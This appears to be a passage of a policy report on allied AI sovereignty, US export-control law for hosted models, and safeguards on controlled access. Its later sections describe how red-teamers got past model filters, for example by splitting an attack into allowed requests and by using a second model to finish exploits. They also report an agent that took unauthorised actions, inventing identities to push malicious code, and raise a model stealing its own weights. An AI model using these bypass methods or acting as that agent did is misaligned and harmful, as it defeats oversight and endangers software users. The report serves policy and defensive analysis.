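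Under joint custody, a rule requiring both states' consent can protect an ally or leave it exposed, depending on which actions need consent. Britain and the United States used such a rule for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain from 1958 to 1963. An American officer and a British officer each held a key, and a launch needed both. If running an AI model also needed both keys, either state could stop the service by withholding its own. An ally that fears a cut-off needs a model that runs without further permission and that can be changed or shut down only if both states agree.

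Even then, a state can unplug machines on its own soil whatever the agreement requires, so the ally is protected only if it hosts the machines. The owner would also want an emergency exception, since a model with a newly discovered dangerous flaw should not keep running while two governments negotiate. Chicago Policy Review suggests treating withdrawal as an emergency safeguard, not a routine means of pressure. Scott and Pan want shared standards backed by technical controls that each side can verify. No government has publicly placed a leading AI model under joint custody, so both proposals are untested.

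### F-35 source code

Allies already depend on military systems they do not fully control, and these systems show what kinds of dependence governments accept. The F-35 fighter is the most familiar example. Britain helped pay for its development and wanted to be able to change its software. In May 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair said in a joint statement that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft so that Britain kept "operational sovereignty". But in 2009 the American official in charge of the programme's international affairs told Reuters that no partner country would receive the source code.

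The partners do control some of the data the aircraft uses. An F-35 identifies threats using mission data files, which describe features such as the radar signals of enemy air defences. Britain, Australia and Canada share a laboratory where they can reprogram these files, and Norway and Italy share another. Both laboratories are on an American base, Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Partners also objected to how much information the aircraft's logistics system sent to the United States, and the programme developed a filter that lets them withhold some of it.

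There is no public case of the United States disabling an F-35 delivered to an ally, and the American programme office said in March 2025 that the aircraft has no kill switch. But the United States removed Turkey, a NATO member and programme partner, from the programme in 2019 after it bought a Russian air defence system, and did not let the first jets Turkey had formally accepted leave the country. Partners also need American software updates and spare parts, without which their aircraft would become less useful over months or years.

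An AI model supplied on the same terms as Britain's F-35s would resemble a sealed copy. The ally could add its own files but not alter the underlying model. The comparison fails for a hosted model. As Chicago Policy Review points out, a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, whereas Washington and the company can keep changing a hosted model. The comparison also understates the owner's risk, because a thief who extracts a model's weights can easily copy them, while breaking the locks on one F-35 would not let Britain build more.

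### Encrypted military GPS

GPS satellites broadcast an open signal for everyone and an encrypted signal, which is harder to jam or fake, for the American military and approved allies. The United States owns the satellites and controls the encryption keys. Allies get equipment and keys under agreements with the Pentagon, most of which are not public.

The published US assurances about GPS mainly concern the open signal. The United States deliberately made that signal less accurate until May 2000, when President Bill Clinton ended the practice. In 2007 the government announced that the next generation of satellites would not have this feature. American law requires the defence secretary to maintain the civilian service free of direct charges. According to the government's GPS website, the United States has never turned the system off since declaring it operational in 1995. There is no publicly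 known case of the United States withdrawing the encrypted service from an ally, although such a step might well stay secret.

European governments built the Galileo satellite navigation system partly because they did not want to rely on one under a foreign military's control. EU ministers approved its development in 2002, and the first services began in December 2016. Galileo has an encrypted signal for governments. When Britain left the European Union, its former partners shut it out of the sensitive security work on that signal. Britain set aside £92 million to study a system of its own and dropped the idea in 2020. Countries that plan to share a model without the United States could also find themselves excluded by their partners.

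GPS is a poor guide to the risk of exposing secrets. A GPS receiver only picks up a signal, so using one does not reveal an allied soldier's location to the United States, but a hosted model has to receive a question to answer it. A company can also close one ministry's account without affecting anyone else, whereas turning off a satellite signal would affect American users and many others.

### Trident

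Britain's nuclear deterrent relies on the United States for its missiles. Britain builds the submarines and the warheads, but it has no factory for the Trident missiles, which come from a pool it shares with the US Navy. The US Navy maintains them in Georgia. A British government white paper of December 2006 nonetheless described the deterrent as operationally independent, because only the prime minister can authorise its use and the order to fire would be sent through British equipment with British codes.

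The Trident Commission, a cross-party group convened by a British think tank, judged in 2014 that this independence would not last long without American help. If the United States withdrew that help completely, the commission expected Britain's nuclear capability to survive for a period "measured in months rather than years". There is no public record of the United States withholding Trident support, but it was a less reliable partner before Trident. Congress ended most wartime nuclear cooperation in 1946, and in 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile that Britain had planned to buy, before agreeing to supply Polaris instead.

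Trident is the best example for those who think partial control is enough. Britain accepts deep dependence on American maintenance because it can still use the weapon without asking permission. A sealed copy of a model with a long-lasting code would offer something similar. But a missile serviced last year can still deter an enemy, while a year-old cyber model may miss flaws that attackers' newer models can find. Trident also deters without being fired, whereas an AI model is useful only if people consult it every day.

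Ukraine's experience in March 2025 is a closer parallel to hosted AI than any of these systems. While pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the United States suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that provides commercial satellite images, as the satellite company Maxar confirmed. Washington did this without touching any Ukrainian equipment, and restored access within about a week. The case shows that cutting off an online service is an easy way to put pressure on a partner, even one at war. It does not prove that Washington would treat Britain or Canada the same way, because Ukraine is not a treaty ally.

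The older systems support a narrower version of the allies' argument. Governments do rely on equipment they cannot build or repair alone for their defence, but they are much more willing to do so when they can use it without permission and when it would degrade only slowly if they lost the supplier. A hosted model can be used only with the supplier's permission, and an ally that lost the supplier would lose the model immediately.

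### Cost and lag

Critics of sovereign models usually argue that few allies could afford a good one. Cohere (2026) is seeking C$7 billion (roughly US$5 billion) in its latest funding round. American AI companies attracted nearly US$286 billion of private investment in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review. It also notes that Europe lacks cheap energy and a unified way to fund a succession of expensive models. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* puts Europe's share of the world's data centres at only about 5%.

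Dividing the money among countries makes this worse. Kerry counts 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects across about 46 countries. Most will presumably be far too small to produce a model that competes with the best American ones. A few larger projects, each backed by several governments, would have a better chance, but no partner would have full control, as Britain found with Galileo.

Cohere has 300 customers and a valuation of C$36 billion, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls it the largest AI company outside the United States and China. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, which is a poor measure of how well its models find software flaws.

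The cost objection is strong if an ally wants to match Mythos 5, but much weaker if it wants a model that is good enough for a particular task. The air force with the spare-parts problem could run a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, as the British government is paying Doubleword to do for other work. Such models trail the best closed ones by a few months, which may hardly matter for planning deliveries but matters a great deal for cyber defence. Cyber defence is also the task for which allies most want the best American models, and their own models would be the poorest substitute there.

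### American chips and more places to steal from

A sovereign model also depends on American hardware. Cosine trains on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has invested in Cohere. The United States controls exports of advanced chips and could block further sales. Kerry argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who promises complete independence, but a chip embargo would give an ally years to adapt, while the order of June 2026 gave an evening. That difference matters to a hospital or an army in the middle of a crisis. Machines the ally already owned would keep running its existing models. The ally would struggle to train a successor and replace broken parts, leaving it in roughly the position of an F-35 operator without American support.

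The risk of theft is a better objection to sealed copies and joint custody. If the United States installed a model in all four of the other Five Eyes countries, a hostile service that failed to get into one site could try the others. Each site would have its own technicians, contractors and cleaners, and the weights would be only as safe as the least secure site. Washington would bear much of the damage from a theft but would not control security at every site. It could reasonably start with one ally and an older model.

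This objection does not apply to a model that an ally trains itself, since stealing it would not expose American weights. Such a model would probably also be weaker, so its theft would do less harm. American officials worried about leaks therefore have some reason to welcome allied models, even if American companies lose sales.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* considers full technological sovereignty neither achievable nor a practical goal. It expects Europe to move national security data to home-grown systems and keep American technology for commercial and industrial users. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also changed suppliers. These are data-processing systems, so the decisions are only indirect evidence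 about AI models, but separating national security from commercial uses seems sensible. An ally needs its own model for work where it cannot tolerate an interruption or let foreigners see its queries. A ministry can find out which of its services an interruption would affect by switching off its hosted models for a day.

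## Whether answering a foreign user's question is an export

Allies fear being cut off from hosted models, but the US government's legal power to cut them off is less certain than the June order suggested. US export law restricts sending technology abroad and revealing it to foreigners in the United States. But when an official in Ottawa sends Mythos 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's machines and only the text of the answer goes to Canada.

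The uncertainty mainly affects models that companies host. A government that built the model or runs it on its own network can refuse a foreigner an account without relying on export law, but it needs statutory authority to stop a company from serving its own customers.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control as exports: the weights, access to the running model, and the dangerous content of particular answers.

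### Weights and the January 2025 rule

Weights fit export law best because, as Rozenshtein puts it, they are the technology itself. Sending them to a server in Germany is an export in the ordinary sense, and giving them to a foreign engineer in California is a deemed export. But a control on weights does not affect ordinary users of a hosted model.

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chips also set a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule gave these weights their own entry, 4E091, on the Commerce Department's list of controlled items.

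According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule stayed in the regulations after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, so companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091.

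The entry was therefore still formally in force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, although he relied on other powers. Since November, no entry has specifically covered model weights. Technology that is not on the list generally needs a licence only for embargoed countries or for forbidden users and uses. An American company could now apparently send a closed model's weights to Britain without a licence, unless the Bureau sent a letter requiring one.

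### The two grounds of the June letter

Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a specific export needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. This one cited two legal grounds.

Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau require a licence for any item subject to its rules, even an unlisted one, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for applying it to all foreigners worldwide. The government could partly justify doing so by pointing to the risk of diversion through friendly countries, since a buyer there can pass a machine part on to Russia. That argument is weaker for a hosted model, because a Canadian user receives only the model's answers and can't pass on the model itself.

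Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind those regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This provision suits a new AI model better and does not depend on a list of hostile countries. However, four members of Congress asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that they said the Act required before the department could treat the models as an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo).

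Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may be right about the letter, but that does not explain how the models came to qualify as an emerging technology.

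Both grounds let the Bureau require licences only for exports, re-exports and transfers, and neither defines the use of a hosted model as one of these. If such use is not one of them, the Bureau cannot require a licence for it on either ground, however dangerous the model is.

Section 744.6 avoids this problem because it restricts the services that Americans may provide to foreign military intelligence, even when no controlled item is transferred. The Bureau could have used it to stop Anthropic from knowingly serving a Russian spy agency, but the rule would not justify cutting off a Canadian bank analyst.

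### Why remote use has not counted as an export

For years the Bureau gave cloud companies advice that conflicts with Lutnick's letter. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have widely relied on. Under these opinions, remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, specifies that the foreign user must be unable to download the software and must not receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology.

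An architect in Toronto who uses an American drafting program through a web browser meets these conditions, and so does a Canadian who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The Bureau's opinions carry less weight than regulations, and the Bureau can change its advice. But it had left all three opinions on its website, so Anthropic had good reason to think it could serve foreign customers without a licence.

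For foreigners inside the United States, the dispute is over what counts as a "release", because a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code.

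The rules for ordinary software make the government's position harder to defend. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An employer in Chicago can therefore give a foreign employee the complete object code of a controlled program without making a deemed export. Under the June letter, the same employee needed a licence to send questions to a model that stayed on Anthropic's machines.

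Critics of the letter also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Bureau require licences for remote use. Congress would have little reason to grant this power if the department already had it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). On 25 June, almost two weeks after Lutnick's letter, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, still maintained that the Bureau could not require a licence when foreigners used controlled chips remotely.

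This argument is weaker than the one from the Bureau's own opinions. A vote by one chamber in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators often pass bills to remove doubt. Some of the bill's supporters were more cautious than Lawler. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, told the House only that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, describes the 2018 Act in similar terms.

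### The government's best reply

The government can reply that hosted models fail one of the conditions in its own opinions, which protect remote use only if the user receives no controlled technology. A drafting program does not output attack code, but a model with flawed safeguards may give it to anyone who finds the flaw, and the Bureau cannot tell in advance who will. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the ban on all foreigners as such a precaution, which would make the case depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive (Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). On that view, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later.

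This argument is serious, especially for Mythos 5, which by design has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. But Harvard Law Review notes that the letter required a licence for the models themselves, did not mention individual answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone make. The argument also treats the chance of receiving controlled technology as actual receipt, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 rule.

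According to Harvard Law Review, the government will probably also argue that access is a slow form of release, because a rival could train its own model on enough of the answers. This argument justifies at most a limit on the number of questions, since one Canadian official could not copy a model by asking a few hundred.

Calling access a release also creates a problem for the government over Fable 5. The regulations do not cover software that its owner has published. If letting people use a model releases it, then offering Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people looks much like publishing it. Commerce could answer that users had to accept Anthropic's terms and never got a copy they could pass on, but it would then be conceding that they did not receive the model. The problem does not arise for Mythos 5 because Anthropic never offered it to the public.

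### When the answer itself is controlled

An answer can be an export even if access to the model is not. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A chatbot's answer can convey such information, as can a drawing, a phone call or an email. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers answers that would help an adversary carry out cyberattacks. This theory avoids the dispute over "release", because the user plainly receives the answer.

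Suppose an American jet-engine maker connects a hosted model to its engineering files. At the company's factory in Ohio, an Indian engineer on a work visa asks the model two questions about turbine blades.

| Question | Reply | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Why do manufacturers cast some blades as a single crystal? | The boundaries between crystals are weak points at high temperatures, as textbooks explain | Published information, outside the rules |
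| How does this company cast its newest blade? | The mould design and furnace settings, taken from an unpublished process sheet | Possibly a deemed export to India that needs a licence |

The United States controls the technology for making certain high-performance turbine blades, so a reply that gives a foreign user that technology could be controlled even though the model is an ordinary commercial product. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool may also need a licence, although a general explanation of a common software flaw is harmless.

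An answer that the model works out for itself is harder to classify. If the model has no access to the company's files but proposes unpublished furnace settings, the reply may still be controlled, because the rules concern what the information makes possible. But the settings may be wrong, and wrong settings are not necessary for making anything. A specialist could need days to check them, while the model replies in seconds. A host could block some obviously sensitive subjects but could not have a lawyer classify every answer.

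### Who would be liable

In the Ohio example, the engine maker would be the most likely target of enforcement, because it connected the files and gave the engineer an account. Civil penalties under export law generally don't require proof that the company knew it was breaking the rules, but criminal penalties require a wilful violation. The model's host could argue that it only transmitted its customer's information. That defence would be much weaker if the controlled answer came from the model's training, because the customer would have supplied only the question. An engineer who emailed the reply to a colleague in India would be making a separate export.

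If providing access is the export, the company that provides it has the first duty to comply. The June letter was addressed to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig warns that customers may also have duties if their foreign employees or contractors can reach a controlled model, directly or through other software. For example, a bank's help-desk program might switch automatically to the newest model. If that model is controlled, the bank would be making deemed exports to its foreign staff without anyone having decided to.

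### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

The Next Web reported that Legion LegalTech, whose Canadian teams had lost access, filed its suit in federal court in Washington, DC, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to building and running its platform.

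The 2018 Act rules out most ordinary court review of the department's decisions, so a challenger must show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Act, and that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from control under a separate emergency-powers law.

A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the order, which gave the government a strong argument that there was nothing left for a judge to decide. Legion could reply that the department might issue a similar order again. The department had changed its view of the danger without accepting that foreign use falls outside export law. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, relied on the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and said their export,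 "including deemed export", no longer needed a licence.

The four members of Congress had also asked whether the department tested other developers' models against the same standard, what would lead it to lift a restriction, and whether it would use public rulemaking for any general control. Kessler's testimony in July suggested that the Bureau wanted to keep its discretion. According to S&P Global, Kessler said companies now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June order. With no ruling against the access theory, the threat of another letter may be enough to make a company cooperate.

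### What the pending bill would change

The *Remote Access Security Act* would give the Bureau a much stronger legal basis for controlling remote access. The U.S. House text covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. It applies if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau could regulate both the companies that provide the access and the people who use it.

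The bill that the House passed applies to any "foreign person", whatever their country. Some of its supporters describe it more narrowly. FDD Action presents it as a measure against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a cosponsor told the House that its definition of remote access was limited to people from such countries. Under the text as passed, a Canadian official would be covered on the same terms as a Chinese one unless the Bureau chose to treat them differently. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

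The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Supporters of tighter controls on China then had more success with other measures. *Tech* (2026), a July news item from Sen. Banks's office, lists three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment as likely additions to the Senate's annual defence bill, but not the Remote Access Security Act.

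### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

In November the Bureau went ahead with its own rule on remote access, but the rule covers computing power, not the use of models. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it.

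If a Chinese developer rented 2,000 such chips in a data centre in Japan to train its own model, a supplier that knew of the plan would need a licence to deliver them, because that amount is above the threshold. If the same developer opened an account on an American chatbot and asked it to debug a program, the rule would not require a licence for the answer. A French ministry could rent the chips or use the chatbot without triggering this part of the rule.

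The Bureau did this without declaring that remote use is an export. It attached the condition to the chips, which have to be shipped, and to later changes in how a data centre uses them. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on cloud services but doesn't entirely overturn it. The Bureau had months to draft the rule and chose a physical export as the basis for its control, which is modest evidence against the theory behind the June letter. But it may only have wanted a rule that would survive a lawsuit, and Morrison Foerster still finds some of the Bureau's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

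### What a court or Congress would have to decide

A court could settle a case like Legion's by deciding only whether a person who uses a hosted model receives controlled technology. If the court said no, the government could still control the weights and particular answers, but it would need another legal power to stop ordinary foreign use. If the court said yes, it would have to explain why its reasoning didn't also cover other American cloud software, which foreigners have used without licences for years. It might limit its ruling to models that readily produce controlled information, but it would then need evidence about how well the models' safeguards work.

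Congress would have to decide more than whether remote use counts as an export. The pending bill regulates access to items that are already subject to export law, so lawyers could still argue about whether a running model is such an item, separate from its weights and the chips it runs on. A law written for models would need to set the level of danger that triggers a licence, specify who measures it, and specify what a host must do about an answer it could not have classified in time.

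For allies, the most important choice is whether such a law treats them differently from adversaries. Without an exemption for allied governments, the pending bill would give a future commerce secretary a much stronger legal basis for cutting off Ottawa's access than Lutnick had in June.

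## Whether controlled use can take the place of releasing the weights

Letting people abroad use a guarded model makes sense only if the host can control what they do with it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that the host can. It started from the point that a trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work when a computer runs it. Developers had mostly debated how much of the file to publish. Shevlane thought this debate had no good answer for a dangerous technology, because no amount of published information would limit users to beneficial uses.

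Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Only people who found a substitute for that code could use the chatbot, and they could use all of it. A host that lets people use a model but keeps the weights can refuse particular uses, much as a laboratory that synthesizes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence.

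Such a service needs use controls, which limit who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls that stop users from altering or copying the model, since they could otherwise get around the use controls. Publishing the weights gives up both kinds of control. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which mostly produced passages of text. Newer models can carry out long tasks on their own and write attack code, so a host's mistakes now matter much more.

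### One request, step by step

Suppose a Dutch government analyst wants to know whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the remote-login software that several hospitals use. The analyst's agency has an account on an American company's hosted model.

The service first checks the user's identity, ideally with a hardware key as well as a password. This keeps out strangers, but it does not stop someone who has taken over an analyst's unlocked laptop, or an authorized analyst who secretly works for another country.

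A user's account determines which version of the model they can use. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and Mythos to vetted organisations. These tiers reduce the number of people who can reach the riskiest abilities, but both versions are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep Fable users from those abilities.

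The host also limits what the model may be used for. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. It prohibits ransomware and attacks on power or water systems, and it intends to allow everyday defence, such as fixing known flaws and analysing logs. The other two categories are low-risk tasks that mostly help defenders and high-risk tasks, such as writing exploits, that both professional testers and criminals carry out. The analyst's question is high-risk, and Anthropic thinks legitimate and harmful requests for such work differ only in who is asking and with what authority. A host can ask about the analyst's authority, but it cannot easily check that the hospitals agreed to the test.

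Next, the service screens the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage filter. For all traffic, a small detector called a probe checks the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe flags something, a separate language model reviews the exchange, and the service uses both results to decide whether to block it. When it does, a Fable user usually gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The filter stops people who openly ask for an attack, but it is much less effective against someone who splits the attack into harmless-looking pieces.

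The filter also screens the answers, which catches innocent questions that lead to dangerous answers, but in long tasks it can act late. Anthropic ran a test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, and a real user would keep whatever the model had written by then.

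The host logs the exchange and, in Anthropic's case, keeps it for 30 days. Staff can then connect requests that looked unrelated when they arrived. If an attacker spreads the work over several months, the early requests may be deleted from the log before the later ones arrive. The log also does not cover what the user does on other systems.

Reviewers who search the logs for patterns have the same blind spot, as tests of Fable 5.1 showed in September 2026. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 classifies one as permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of these produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got a working exploit by using a second, weaker model to supply the parts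 that turned the material into a weapon. A reviewer at Anthropic would have seen only the harmless requests to Fable 5.1, not what the second model added.

If reviewers find misuse, they can close the analyst's account or withdraw one ability from every user, but neither step recovers an exploit the analyst has already saved.

These steps mainly guard against a user with bad intentions, but an honest user can also cause harm if the model exceeds its instructions. In the August exercise at AISI, the British testing institute, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human rejected the code. AISI ran the exercise without the usual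 filters, but an allied cyber agency might well ask for the same settings.

### How long the safeguards hold

Public tests up to 2026 show that skilled people can get past the safeguards of leading models, but that it takes them longer than it used to. In its December 2025 report on AI trends, AISI said it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours, over several generations of models, to find a universal bypass, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) put the improvement at roughly 40-fold, though protection varied between companies.

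Several hours is still not long for a foreign intelligence service. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Attackers can also automate the work. In February, AISI published a technique that automatically generates universal bypasses, even against the best-defended systems.

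Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The table lists the main tests of Fable 5 from June and Fable 5.1 from September.

| Tester and model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions within hours; later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable complete ones |
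| Public bounty, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours | No universal bypass; two that each worked on one simple task |
| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task, with the option of going back after a block | About 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
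| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |

The public bounty's 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they appear, because participants attacked a stand-in for Fable 5, could not use fully automated tools, and could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. AISI got further in a few days than anyone in either bounty, so skill and freedom of method seem to matter more than the number of attempts. AISI warned that its findings were interim and did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. The result was mixed by Anthropic's own standard, since the safeguards against single questions failed within hours while those against complete attacks lasted through the test.

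Anthropic had withheld the new model from AISI, so AISI did not take part in the September tests. Anthropic and outside companies it worked with produced the September results, although Gray Swan wrote its own tasks. The results are encouraging, but they do not show whether the people who made the most progress in June would have failed in September.

Stronger filters also block more legitimate work. At launch, the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Security professionals had a much worse experience. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model refused even to read a blog post, and that security researcher Matt Suiche said asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.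 The average doesn't show this because most users never ask about security.

Anthropic later relaxed the rules. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only the compiled version. Hospitals often have only the compiled version too. If the Dutch analyst cannot get the source code from the vendor, Fable 5.1 will not search the program, and the agency will need Mythos.

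### Whether one bypass was too many

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that Amazon's bypass was narrow. As Anthropic understood it, the researchers had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had found a few minor ones that were already public. The statement also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new models.

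The government published no technical reply, but its order implied that one working bypass was enough to justify it. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reported that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China, whereas Anthropic described a bypass of Fable 5 alone. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a broad enough bypass of Fable 5's filters would give any subscriber the abilities of Mythos 5. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades". Friendly researchers had found a bypass within two days, so an official could reasonably ask how many others a hostile agency had found and kept secret.

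However, the system card that Anthropic published on 9 June, three days before the order, had already described AISI's bypass. The bypass got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting flaws, and later sometimes to carry out several steps of an attack, which looks more serious than what Amazon reported. If officials thought any bypass was unacceptable, they had grounds to object on the day of the launch. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the bypasses disclosed to it were benign or minor and gave no help specific to Mythos. The claim about Mythos may be true, but "minor" understates what AISI's bypass did.

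Anthropic then trained a new filter on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. At a 99% block rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic maintains that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. A run of 100 similar attempts should also be visible in the logs. But the figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop bypasses that nobody has reported.

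The new filter also caused more false alarms in routine coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an account of the episode on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that the model had become more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions.

As a longer-term answer, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have scored high before the flaw became public in December 2021, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

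The bypass in the Amazon report would also get the lowest rating if, as Anthropic found, other models can do everything the report describes. A shared scale could prevent some disputes, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring. It would not have settled this one, because the government's best argument concerned undiscovered bypasses, which the scale does not rate.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

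All these controls fail if someone steals the weights. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of protection against theft in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A site at level one can withstand amateurs; at level two, skilled individual hackers; at level three, criminal groups and disloyal employees; at level four, routine operations by the most capable states; and at level five, those states' highest-priority operations. The researchers judged that level five was out of reach at the time and would need help from national security agencies.

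Developers have made some progress since. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including early limits on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at attackers less capable than the strongest states, roughly RAND's third level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for preventing harm from its own models during internal use, which suggests that the company now considers the risk that a model might steal its own weights.

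But RAND defined the levels by the attackers a site can withstand, and attackers have improved too. OpenAI's newest models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network, though nobody was defending it. A site that could keep out a criminal gang in 2024 may not be able to once the gang has a model like that.

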